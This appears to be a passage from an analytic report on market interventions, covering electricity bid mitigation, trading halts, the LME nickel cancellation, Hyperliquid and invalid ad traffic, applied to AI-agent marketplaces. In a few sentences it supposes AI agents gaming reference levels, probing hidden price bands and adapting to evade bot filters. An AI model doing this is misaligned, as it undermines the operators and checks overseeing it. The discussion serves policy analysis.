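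Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late trading. A side with odds of at least 90 per cent just before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a late push went against it. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million from these contracts over two months, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Hedging is an unlikely explanation, because an almost decided contract barely responds to the bitcoin price, so its holder has little to hedge.

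The two-part test described earlier requires harm to both accuracy and liquidity, so an operator applying it would have left this contract alone. In Dai and colleagues' model, the conduct makes bitcoin prices less informative but the market more liquid, because dealers, as in the Mulheren case, have little to fear from someone who trades for a side deal. Consistent with the model, the number of bitcoins on offer at Binance rose around closes with near-even odds.

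Polymarket announced a new rule at the end of July, after Bloomberg reported the research. The contract settled on the average price over 30 seconds from 7 August, and over 60 seconds from 14 August. With a 60-second average, a trader who moves bitcoin's price by $30 for ten seconds moves the settlement price by only $5. Dai and colleagues used the same method to identify 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from suspicious contracts in the 79 days before the change. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

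Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Dai and colleagues picked the accounts for their large profits, and traders picked that way tend to do worse later if luck played any part. The changed delays on taker orders also fall in the second period. But the late burst of trading on Binance largely disappeared too, and the remaining pushes no longer decided who won. Those two results do not depend on which accounts Dai and colleagues picked, and a delay on Polymarket's orders would not stop anyone from trading on Binance.

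Traders also did not adapt by spreading their buying over the full minute. A longer contract gives similar protection, because ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the line. In the 15-minute contract, late trading rose by only about 7 per cent even under the old rule. From the start, CME Group had settled its hourly event contracts on an average over 30 or 60 seconds. An agent marketplace can also use averages for payments that would otherwise depend on a single moment, for example by basing a monthly bonus on an agent's average rating over the month instead of its rating on the last day.

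### Replacing a bid in an electricity auction

Averaging did not require Polymarket to judge individual trades, but American grid operators replace individual bids even when they break no law. A grid operator buys electricity through an auction and usually pays every power station it uses the same price, set by the bid of the most expensive station it needs. When the grid cannot meet high demand without a particular station, that station's owner can bid far above cost and raise the price paid to every station.

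The New York Independent System Operator, which runs that state's grid, uses a conduct and impact test. It compares each power station's bid with a reference level, an estimate of what the station would bid if it faced competition. Under the tariff's long-standing thresholds for most of the state, a bid fails the conduct part if it exceeds the reference level by 300 per cent or by $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. The operator then calculates the market price twice, once with the bid and once with the reference level. If the bid raised the price by 200 per cent or by $100, whichever is lower, it also fails the impact part, and the operator replaces it with the reference level.

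Suppose the grid needs 850 megawatts for one hour, and the gas station has a reference level of $60.

| Station | Capacity (MW) | Bid per MWh | Output with the original bids (MW) | Output after the replacement (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 600 | $30 | 600 | 600 |
| Gas | 300 | $175 | 50 | 250 |
| Oil | 200 | $90 | 200 | 0 |
| Market price | | | $175 | $60 |

The highest bid allowed is the lower of $240 (the $60 reference level plus 300 per cent) and $160 (the reference level plus $100), so the bid of $175 fails. Substituting the reference level cuts the price by $115, from $175 to $60. This also exceeds the $100 limit, so the operator replaces the gas station's bid with $60. Buyers save $97,750 in the hour. If the gas station's cost equals its reference level, its owner would have gained only $5,750 from the high bid, because most of the extra money would have gone to the other two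 stations. Another $6,000 would have been wasted on running the oil station while cheaper gas capacity stood idle.

The impact part prevents many needless interventions. If the oil station had 300 megawatts, it and the hydro station could supply everything, and the price with the high gas bid would be $90. Because competition from these stations would limit the increase to $30, the operator would leave the bid in place, and the gas station would not run.

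The result depends on how the operator sets the reference level. Under New York's tariff, the operator starts with the station's accepted bids in similar conditions over the previous 90 days, takes the mean or the median, whichever is lower, and adjusts it for fuel prices. If there are too few bids, the operator can use past market prices at the station's location in the cheaper hours when the station ran. Otherwise, the operator consults the owner and estimates the cost of fuel, maintenance and emission permits. The estimate can also include an opportunity cost, for instance when the station can run for only a limited number of hours and those hours would be worth more next week.

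Past bids are easy to collect, but a bidder can use them to raise its reference level gradually. If the gas station keeps bidding $150 and wins, those bids enter the record and raise its reference level, and so the highest bid it can make without failing the test. A learning agent could discover this without anyone planning it, as long as it earned more by bidding a little higher each week. Estimates based on fuel costs are harder to push up but take more work to produce.

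A limit of $100 or 300 per cent also leaves room for large markups. It would miss the freight carriers that quote $1,200 for a haul costing $1,000, because a markup of 20 per cent is far too small. New York uses a stricter limit in parts of New York City where power lines are often full and few stations can serve customers:

limit above the reference level = 0.02 × average price × 8,760 ÷ constrained hours

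If the average price is $50 and the lines are full for 876 of the year's 8,760 hours, a bid may exceed its reference level by $10. If they are full for only 88 hours, it may do so by about $100. In either case, the owner can raise the year's average price by roughly 2 per cent but cannot repeat a large markup every day. A freight operator could likewise allow small markups on routes where one or two carriers are nearly always the only choice, and larger ones where shortages are rare.

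PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, first checks who else could supply the power. If demand cannot be met without a supplier and its two largest rivals, PJM can hold that supplier to an offer based on its costs. This catches a modest markup by a supplier that faces no real competition, but it can also cap the offer of a supplier that was not trying to raise the price.

Replacing bids would be harder for the operator of an agent marketplace than charging a fee or imposing a delay. Grid operators know each station's fuel and approximate efficiency, whereas a carrier's cost depends on where its trucks are. A freight marketplace also cannot force a carrier to drive for a price it rejected. The marketplace could hide an excessive quote or show shippers the estimated cost beside it. It could replace the quote only if carriers had agreed to that when they joined.

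### California and the test of purpose

In California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, lawful bids had large effects and the operator had weak tools. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated that spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59 per cent of the increase to market power, meaning sellers' ability to hold prices above the competitive level, and 21 per cent to higher production costs. The rest was extra income that suppliers would have earned from the shortage even under perfect competition.

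Traders also exploited particular market rules. In a scheme that the energy company Enron called "Death Star", a trader scheduled power across a congested line in the direction that appeared to relieve the congestion, collected a payment for it, and sent the power back over lines outside the operator's control. Because the schedules formed a loop, they delivered no electricity to customers and did not relieve the congestion. In "Ricochet", a trader bought power inside California, exported it on paper and sold it back as an import to avoid the state's price cap. The operator's protocols contained a general clause against gaming, but sellers disputed whether it covered such schemes.

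In November 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale power markets, adopted a broad rule in response. It prohibited actions "without a legitimate business purpose" that were intended to manipulate prices or foreseeably could do so. "Death Star" clearly falls under such a rule, because sending power in a circle serves no legitimate business purpose. High bids are much harder to prohibit this way, since seeking a higher price is an ordinary business purpose. The rule therefore applied more easily to the trading schemes than to the market power that Borenstein and colleagues found to be the larger cause of the higher bills.

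FERC withdrew the rule in February 2006. Congress had given it a new power against manipulation in 2005, modelled on securities law, and FERC had used that power to ban intentional or reckless fraud. If FERC had kept the older rule, it would have judged the same trade by two standards, the older of which depended only on what the trader could have foreseen. FERC decided that the overlap would confuse sellers and that the new ban covered the serious cases.

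A marketplace that copied the 2003 wording would have similar trouble with AI agents, since a shipper whose agent floods carriers with requests has a legitimate purpose too. A change in pricing stopped schemes like "Death Star" more reliably. In 2009 California began to price power separately at each point on its grid, so traders who sent power in a circle were no longer paid for relieving congestion they hadn't relieved.

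## Halting a market and cancelling trades

Fees, delays and replacement bids change the terms of future trades. An operator can also halt trading or cancel trades already made. Neither step requires proof that anyone misbehaved, so both can hurt participants who followed every rule.

### Price bands and pauses

A circuit breaker is an automatic pause or limit that starts when a price or other measure crosses a set threshold. American share markets tightened theirs after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), exchanges first paused individual shares during extreme price swings. They then replaced those pauses with a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which also blocks trades at extreme prices. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange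 Commission.) The exchanges' joint rulebook, the LULD Plan, sets out how it works:

1. A central data system averages the share's trade prices over the past five minutes. This average becomes the new reference price if it differs from the old one by at least 1 per cent.
2. The system sets a band on each side, at reference price ± (reference price × percentage). For shares above $3, the percentage is 5 for those in the main indices and 10 for most others. Cheaper shares get wider bands.
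3. No trade may take place outside the bands. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper one, the share enters a "limit state".
4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders waiting at the band within 15 seconds, trading continues as normal.
5. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

Suppose a share in a main index has a reference price of $25, so its price bands are $23.75 and $26.25. An agent selling a large holding uses up every bid above the lower band and offers its last 20,000 shares at $23.75. If buyers take all of them within 15 seconds, trading continues. If they take only 12,000 and the agent leaves the rest on offer, the exchange pauses the share, and people have five minutes to find out whether there is any news.

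The bands limit how fast a price moves but not how far, because the reference price follows the market. A price that fell steadily by 4 per cent every five minutes would drop 22 per cent in half an hour without touching a band.

A pause may also encourage the selling it is meant to calm. Someone who has to sell today and sees the price nearing the level that triggers a pause may sell at once to avoid being locked in, which pushes the price closer to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect. It seemed to happen in China in January 2016, under a new rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause it reached 7 per cent within minutes, and the regulator withdrew the rule that night, after four trading days. But investors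 had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the American pauses introduced after the flash crash. They found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. Pauses helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. AI agents could worsen a rush to sell before a pause, because they can track exactly how far the price is from the band that triggers it, and copies of one model may all decide to sell at the same distance.

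### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of the flash crash, some shares had no serious buyers or sellers left. The only remaining orders were "stub quotes", which market makers had posted at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to accept them. So some trades took place at a penny and others at $100,000. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities traded at least 60 per cent away from their prices at 2.40pm. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed but let many others at very low prices stand.

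The exchanges chose the 60 per cent cut-off on the day of the trades. Their guidelines for events involving several securities set a minimum threshold of 10 per cent away from the reference price, but let them choose any higher one. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc* (2010) describes the choice as "not clear or transparent" to market participants and says it added to the confusion. If a share had stood at $40 at 2.40pm, the exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $15 but not one at $17, and neither seller could have known this when they sold.

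The exchanges then fixed the cut-offs in advance. In an event affecting more than 20 securities, they would cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from the reference price.

A malfunction at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 was a hard test of the new rules. The firm had installed new code incorrectly in late July, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered an old, defective function. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC, Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $1.16 per share traded.

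The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to go beyond the rules to rescue Knight, the firm responsible for the irregular trading. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". Cancelling more trades would have taken money from people who had dealt with Knight in good faith and given other firms less reason to test their software.

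Knight's case also shows a weakness of price-based safeguards. Most of its trades were at prices not extreme enough for cancellation, and the damage came from the number of trades. A limit on messages or total purchases, like ESMA's "hard blocks", could have stopped the software much sooner.

### The nickel market in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the main market for industrial metals, and businesses around the world use its three-month nickel price in their contracts. In early 2022 several companies, the best known being the Chinese group Tsingshan, held large short positions in nickel, which lose money when the price rises. Many of these positions came from private deals that the LME could not see.

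The price of nickel rose after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine. Each rise forced companies with short positions to pay more margin, the cash that a clearing house collects in case somebody defaults. Some bought contracts to close their positions, which raised the price further and led to more margin calls, a cycle traders call a short squeeze.

One of the LME's price bands was meant to limit large moves over about an hour. On 7 March the nickel price hit this band for the first time, and staff widened it from $2,350 to $6,000. Nickel closed that day at $48,075, up 66 per cent. A committee considered a daily price limit but rejected it, partly because a limit might block a genuine change in price. The later court judgment and the *Final Notice* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, describe what happened next.

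| London time, 8 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.00am | Trading opens, with a small team in Hong Kong on duty |
| 4.49am | With nickel at $60,000, the team switches off the price bands |
| About 5.30am | The chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, wakes and sees the price on his phone |
| 6.08am | The price peaks at $101,365 |
| 7.24am | Managers learn that margin calls would total $19.7 billion |
| 8.15am | The LME suspends nickel trading |
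| 12.05pm | The LME cancels every nickel trade made since midnight |

The Hong Kong team switched off the bands because they were rejecting genuine orders and traders were complaining. The team had been trained to let such orders through, and nobody had told it that managers in London were worried. It emailed price alerts to mailboxes that no one read at night. The price rose $41,365 in 79 minutes, whereas the wide band would have limited moves to about $6,000 an hour.

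At nine o'clock executives discussed what to do about the morning's trades. The clearing house expected at least five member firms to default if the trades stood and it collected margin at the new prices. Using the previous evening's price instead would have cut the extra margin to $750 million, but the head of the clearing house feared that it would then hold too little cash to cover defaults. Adjusting the prices of the trades would have bound people to deals they might never have made. Chamberlain therefore decided to cancel. Since nobody could identify the minute when the market had become disorderly, he cancelled every trade made after the previous evening's close.

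The cancelled trades were worth $12 billion by the court's estimate and $13.4 billion by the FCA's. The cancellation mainly hurt those who had sold at high prices. The hedge fund Elliott estimated its lost profit at $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street estimated its own at $15 million. Companies with short positions avoided huge margin calls, and anyone who had bought near the peak was released from the purchase.

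### A lawful cancellation and a fine

Elliott and Jane Street sued, arguing that the LME had exceeded its powers, had heard from firms facing margin calls but not from sellers, and had failed to investigate why the price had risen. They said a short squeeze was an economically rational explanation for the rise, so the market was not disorderly.

In *Elliott Associates LP & Ors v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2023), the High Court judges Swift and Bright rejected every argument made by Elliott and Jane Street. The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", which the judges took to mean only in exceptional cases. Elliott and Jane Street had accepted those rules when they chose to trade there. The judges noted that neither the law nor the rulebook defined an "orderly" market, and they let the LME use its own reasonable test. Chamberlain had asked whether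 the supply of or demand for physical nickel could explain the price, and a squeeze on traders did not count as an explanation. The judges also thought that consulting sellers would have told him nothing new.

After the ruling, Jane Street warned that traders need confidence that exchanges will respect "trades entered in good faith" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the appeal court accepted that Elliott's agreements counted as property, but held that the LME's power to cancel had always been one of their terms. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, ending the litigation (LME, *Judicial review*).

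Two months later the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. The fine was for poor preparation, including untrained night staff, poor arrangements for alerting managers and no written policy on switching off the bands, and not for the cancellation itself. The court had considered whether Chamberlain's decision was reasonable in the position he faced at nine o'clock, while the FCA considered whether the exchange had adequate controls beforehand. An operator can therefore have good grounds for a drastic step and still be at fault for the weak controls that made it necessary.

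The court and the regulator disagreed about whether switching off the price bands affected the price. Swift and Bright concluded that it had no real effect, because traders could have phoned to confirm that their orders were genuine. The FCA found that it let the price rise much faster. The FCA's view is more convincing on this point, because it interviewed the Hong Kong team, whereas the judges had no evidence about why the team acted. Phone calls also take time, and one purpose of a band is to cause delay. But, as the LME pointed out in a response quoted in Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the disorder.

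When nickel trading resumed, the LME limited daily price moves to 15 per cent. If that limit had applied from 7 March, the price could have reached at most about $38,200 on the second day. The squeeze would have continued because companies with short positions would still have needed to buy, and LME managers had worried that a halt would only lead to a bigger move later. The limit would mainly have given those companies time to raise cash and the exchange time to find out who owed what.

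### Hyperliquid and the JELLY contract

The LME could rely on a rulebook that its users had accepted, but the crypto exchange Hyperliquid had much less to rely on when it intervened in March 2025. Hyperliquid runs on its own blockchain and has no conventional regulator. Its validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, can vote to remove a contract.

On 26 March a trader opened a short position of about $4 million in a contract on JELLY, a thinly traded crypto token, while using other accounts to bet that the token would rise. The trader then withdrew collateral from the short account. Hyperliquid's software closed that account's position and passed it to a shared vault funded by users' deposits. Heavy buying of the token elsewhere pushed its price up more than fourfold, which left the vault with a paper loss of over $10 million.

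The validators voted to remove the contract and settled it at $0.0095, roughly the price at which the trader had opened the short position and far below the market price. The vault made a profit of about $700,000. The foundation behind Hyperliquid promised to compensate other users, except those whose accounts it had flagged.

Each of the trader's steps used a function that Hyperliquid offered to everyone. Some crypto traders believe that anything a protocol's software accepts is fair, and on that view the validators took away legitimate winnings. The trader Avraham Eisenberg made a similar defence after taking about $110 million from another crypto platform, Mango Markets, in 2022 by pushing up the price of a token and borrowing against it. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 a judge overturned the verdict. On the wire fraud charge, the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made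 a false statement to Mango Markets, which had no rule against what he did.

That ruling does not oblige an operator to pay out on a distorted price, because conduct that deceives nobody can still make a price worthless. Removing the JELLY contract was therefore easier to defend than the settlement price, which the validators chose afterwards and which rescued the exchange's own vault. Limits on position size would have been better protection. Hyperliquid later tied these limits more closely to a token's total market value and restricted how much of the vault's money could be used to take over failed positions.

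### Rules for halts and cancellations between agents

Knight's trading partners could work out which trades would stand, but sellers in the flash crash, the nickel market and the JELLY contract had to wait for somebody to decide. This is a strong reason to publish cut-offs for cancellation. The case for publishing exact halt thresholds is weaker, because traders may rush to trade before a threshold is reached. European rules require trading venues to publish their policies on volatility but let them keep the specific settings private. AI agents would probably soon discover these settings, since they can find a price band by sending orders until the platform rejects one.

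A threshold is of little use if junior staff can remove it during the emergency it was designed for. The London Metal Exchange had no written rule on who could switch off its price bands, and it kept no reliable record of their settings. Before it opens, an agent marketplace should decide who can switch off its thresholds and how it will record their settings. It may still need a general power to cancel trades, since no set of thresholds covers every crisis, but it could reserve that power for cases where many participants would otherwise fail.

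Even a justified cancellation can harm agents that were helping to correct a price. Suppose a contract normally costs $50 but has jumped to $80 on one platform and $78 on another. An agent sells at $80 and buys at $78, for a profit of $2. If the first platform cancels the sale and the price falls back to $50, the agent is left with a contract that it bought for $78 and has lost $28. It should therefore not make the trade if it thinks the chance of cancellation is above one in 15. If an operator is known for cancelling trades, sellers may stay away when a price is soaring, which is when their sales would help most to bring it down.

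Cancelling a trade also does more harm the longer the operator waits, because agents quickly make further deals that depend on it. A carrier's agent that wins a load from Leeds to Bristol may book a return load and turn down other work within seconds. If the operator cancels the first booking after a minute, the agent may be able to undo the rest. After eight hours, roughly the span of the cancelled nickel trades, the truck could already be in Bristol. A freight marketplace could reduce this harm by treating each booking as provisional for its first minute, as long as the agents know not to commit a truck before then.

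## Advertising auctions: invalid traffic, quality scores and duplicate bids

The London Metal Exchange spent almost three years in litigation over one morning's cancelled trades. Advertising platforms, by contrast, routinely cancel charges for views and clicks, because each charge is small and the platform doesn't have to accuse anyone. They also rank advertisements by quality as well as price, and ban a few tactics that would otherwise look like ordinary business.

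### From page load to payment

Suppose someone opens a recipe page that has room for one advertisement.

1. The site's owner, known as the publisher, offers the space through one or more supply-side platforms, which sell ad space for publishers.
2. Each supply-side platform sends a bid request to demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. The request describes the page, the space and usually the visitor's device.
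3. Each demand-side platform picks a client's ad and returns a bid.
4. The highest bid normally wins, and the ad loads on the page.
5. Measurement software counts a view once the ad starts to appear, and a click if the visitor makes one.
6. Measurers remove the views and clicks that should not count, and the advertiser pays for the rest.

Search advertising involves fewer parties, because the search engine owns the page and runs the auction itself. It may run several auctions for one page. Google's *Improving Search ads relevance lower down the page* (2025) explains that the ads at the top and bottom come from separate auctions.

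Publishers learn from bids what their ad space is worth. Advertisers treat views and clicks as evidence of human attention and use them to decide what to bid next. They bid before they can see the page, so they also depend on the bid request to know where the ad will run. A seller that names a newspaper's site but runs the ad elsewhere has lied, so intervening needs no new justification. Cases where the statements are true and the clicks are real are harder.

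### Filtering out views and clicks

Invalid traffic means ad views or clicks that do not come from genuine human interest. The industry's standard for detecting it is the *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) from the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that accredits companies that measure audiences. The standard separates "general" from "sophisticated" invalid traffic by how hard the traffic is to detect.

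Software can find general invalid traffic with routine checks, such as comparing each visitor with lists of declared crawlers (programs that announce themselves as automated) and data centres known for automated traffic. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis, several pieces of evidence or a human investigator. This kind includes infected home computers that browse by themselves, groups of people paid to click, and ads hidden under other ads. A click from an infected laptop comes from an ordinary home internet address, so an analyst may notice it only because thousands of laptops load the same pages in the same order. The council requires accredited companies to filter general invalid traffic but only encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind.

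An ad view can be invalid even if nobody did anything wrong. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the Media Rating Council does not use the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that measurers cannot always discern. A program that archives web pages, for example, is not designed to cheat advertisers. It can keep reading pages, but its views don't count and advertisers don't pay for them.

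The council prefers companies to filter traffic after the ad has loaded. If a bot gets no ad, its owner can tell that it has been detected and change its behaviour until the ads return. According to Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality*, the company removes some traffic before anyone bids, but tries to avoid giving visitors any sign that they have been flagged. An AI agent that learns by trial and error could probably use such signs faster than a human programmer.

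Late filtering also makes the system hard to check from outside. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that ads for Lego, Visa and other brands had gone to declared bots running in Google's data centres. The Media Rating Council replied that this did not show a failure by the measurement companies it accredits, since they do not decide who gets an ad and they filter afterwards. That is a fair answer about measurement, but the council also says it has no insight into billing, so its audits cannot establish whether those brands were refunded.

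### Who pays for a refund

According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, the company removes invalid clicks from an advertiser's bill if it finds them before the end of the month. If it finds them later, it credits the advertiser "when appropriate and possible". An advertiser that suspects more invalid clicks can ask for an investigation covering the last 60 days and submit its server logs as evidence. Google will report any extra credit but will not reveal which clicks it judged invalid.

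The publisher bears much of the cost, because it earns nothing from a view that the advertiser doesn't pay for. MonetizeMore warns that invalid traffic can wipe out all the revenue Google has not yet paid a publisher (Rijo, 2026, *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*). MonetizeMore sells publishers protection against bots, so it has an interest in the warning, but Google itself says it may suspend a publisher with a lot of invalid traffic. Bots can visit a site uninvited, so innocent publishers may lose money too.

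Google freezes its campaign figures at the end of each month, so a later refund corrects the bill but not the reported click count. Suppose an advertiser pays $1 each for 1,000 clicks and makes 50 sales, and Google refunds 200 of the clicks after the month ends. Each sale cost $16, but the campaign report still shows $20, and an advertiser that relies on it may bid too little the next month. Google offers a separate report with corrected figures and first explained it in a help document in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads documents invalid activity credit report for the first time* (2026).

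### Visits by shopping agents

Google's definitions of invalid traffic do not mention AI agents, and they conflict on how to classify a shopping agent that opens every sponsored link to compare kettles. Google defines invalid traffic by the lack of genuine interest in the advertiser's business, but the agent's user does want a kettle. The "automated browsing" category doesn't describe the agent either, because it covers programs that act "without user involvement". However, Google's *Invalid clicks* lists clicks from automated tools as invalid.

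The industry has not settled the question. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "agentic validity", meaning how to treat an agent's exposure to ads when a human is involved, among the grey areas. The council plans to issue new standards in phases until early 2027. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance in 2026 to help publishers decide which bots and agents to admit and on what terms, according to MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab tackles the growing AI bot problem* (2026). A publisher could admit an agent and still not know whether an advertiser should pay for its visit.

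In the meantime, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, two of the largest measurement companies, Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, have treated agents as bots by counting their visits as general invalid traffic. After Integral Ad Science flagged a rise in such traffic at the online magazine Salon, one mid-sized buyer stopped advertising there, although many of the visitors were people. Other publishers had seen less of the problem. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for many sites, called it "more fear right now than reality".

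Recent data suggest that many of these visitors are shopping. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of the agent requests recorded by the security company HUMAN in October 2026 went to product and search pages. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft's analytics tool Clarity recorded a checkout in 25 per cent of sessions involving an AI agent and 15 per cent of human sessions. The Clarity figures don't show whether the agent or its principal checked out, and people may use an agent mainly when they have already decided to buy. Even so, this traffic seems to have some commercial interest behind it.

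How much an agent's click is worth depends on how often such clicks lead to a sale. Suppose a shop makes $12 on each kettle. If one in 12 people who click its ad buys a kettle, a person's click is worth $1. If the agent opens 30 links and buys from one of them, its click is worth 40 cents on average. An advertiser that pays $1 for the agent's click therefore pays too much, but if the click isn't charged at all, the advertiser gets a useful visit for free. If agents make 30 per cent of the clicks and the report doesn't separate them, the average click is worth 82 cents. Advertisers will then bid 82 cents for every click, and publishers with only human readers will earn too little.

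Views are different, because much advertising works by being seen, and the customer never sees the pages the agent reads. An advertiser has little reason to pay the human rate for an agent's view unless the ad can influence the agent.

The best solution is probably to count agents separately, so that advertisers can set their own price for them. The council's 2020 standard already does something similar for people who browse to earn rewards. It says measurers should report this browsing as a distinct part of valid traffic if it is done openly and without aiming to manipulate the figures. Zagorski, in *Advertising's next audience isn't human*, also argues for distinguishing trusted agents from wasteful automated traffic, though he writes for DoubleVerify, which could sell that service.

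Counting agents separately requires them to identify themselves, but Digiday reports that the newest AI browsers look just like people in a site's logs. The present treatment also gives developers a reason to stop declaring their agents, because a publisher will want to block a declared agent that earns it nothing and frightens its advertisers.

### Ranking by bid and quality

Filtering sorts clicks into valid and invalid, so it doesn't address the many ads that are lawful and honest but of little use to anyone. Search engines deal with these by ranking ads by the bid multiplied by estimated quality. The simplest estimate is the number of clicks the ad is likely to get. Suppose three advertisers compete for one space next to a search for kettles, and the winner pays for each click.

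| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected clicks per 1,000 views | Score (bid × clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of links to other shops | $4.00 | 10 | $40 |
| Kettle shop | $2.50 | 30 | $75 |
| Department store | $2.00 | 25 | $50 |

The page of links bids the most but comes last. The kettle shop wins and, under the usual pricing rule, pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score of $50. With 30 clicks expected from 1,000 views, the price is $50 ÷ 30, or $1.67 per click, and the search engine expects to earn $50. If it had sold the space to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, it would have earned $25, from 10 clicks at $2.50 each. In this case, the operator earns more by favouring the ad that people want.

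The page of links isn't banned, and it can still win by bidding more than $7.50 or by improving its ad until the ad gets at least 19 clicks per 1,000 views. An error in the estimate also does limited damage. If the search engine underrates the kettle shop by a tenth, the shop still wins but pays $1.85 instead of $1.67, whereas if a filter wrongly rejected the shop, it would lose all its customers.

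Clicks alone are a poor measure of an ad's quality, because a misleading ad may get plenty of them. Search engines therefore also consider how well the ad fits the search and how useful its landing page is. Advertisers can find these judgements hard to dispute because the exact formulas are secret.

Invalid traffic can also distort quality scores. Google's examples of such traffic include false views intended to lower a rival's click rate. If somebody loads the kettle shop's ad another 1,000 times without clicking, its apparent rate falls from 30 clicks per 1,000 views to 15. Its score drops to $37.50, below both competitors' scores, although real customers are no less likely to click. Shopping agents could have the same effect by accident if they load some ads more often than others and never click. An operator that ranks by past behaviour therefore has to filter such traffic out of its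 records first.

A freight marketplace could apply this method to requests for quotes. It could put requests from shippers that usually book near the top of each carrier's list, and requests from an agent that books once in 5,600 requests at the bottom. The operator would not need to limit requests or find misconduct. New shippers would have no record, a "cold start" difficulty that the Media Rating Council lists among the risks of AI in advertising auctions. The operator could start newcomers at the average for previous newcomers and adjust their position as they book.

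### Several ads for one business

The ranking system scores each ad separately, so it cannot stop one business from filling every space with good ads. A kettle shop with four well-written ads might take all four places at the top of a page, and the customer would see one shop instead of four. Google's *Update to the Unfair advantage policy (April 2025)* (2025) addresses this by forbidding advertisers from trying to place several ads for the same business, app or website "in a single ad location". Google gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account for breaking this rule.

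Those last words were new. Until April 2025, Google generally limited each advertiser to one location on a page. It then let those with an ad at the top compete for the bottom as well. Google reported that in tests the change raised the rate of highly relevant ads by about 10 per cent, and sales and other desired actions from bottom ads by about 14 per cent. It observed that people often scroll down and then return to the top when they find nothing better.

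The 14 per cent figure does not show that advertisers as a whole gained that much. If a customer who would have clicked the shop's top ad clicks its bottom ad instead, the figure rises without an extra sale. It also doesn't show how much the displaced advertisers lost. Search Engine Land's *Google’s double-serving dilemma* questions the effect on fairness and competition when many advertisers already face rising prices per click. Google has a financial interest in the practice, because an extra bidder in the bottom auction tends to raise the price there.

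In an agent marketplace, a limit of one listing per agent would achieve little, because a business could make fifty copies of its agent. The limit has to apply to each business, so the operator must know which agents each business runs.

### Pages built to carry ads

Some publishers make pages mainly to show advertising. Suppose one buys visitors for 4 cents each through ads on social networks. Each visitor scrolls past 30 ads, for which the publisher charges $2 per thousand views, so it collects 6 cents per visitor and makes a profit of 2 cents. The visitors are human and the ads appear on their screens, so a filter for invalid traffic would not reject the views. The advertisers get the views they paid for but very little attention.

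The ANA, the American advertisers' association, covered 21 advertisers, $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion views in its 2023 study of automated ad buying. Only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached consumers. Another 29 cents went on fees, and 35 cents went on "made for advertising" pages, invalid traffic, and ads that nobody could see or measure.

The association's later reports measure made-for-advertising pages separately. These pages received 0.39 per cent of spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA (2025), and 1.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026). The 2026 report also names "AI slop", low-quality material that AI produces in bulk, as an emerging type. Some of the increase in spending may come from newcomers that had not yet stopped buying space on such pages, since the number of participating advertisers rose from 54 to 86 in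 the first quarter of 2026. The share across the whole market could be a good deal higher, because companies that join such a programme probably take more care than most.

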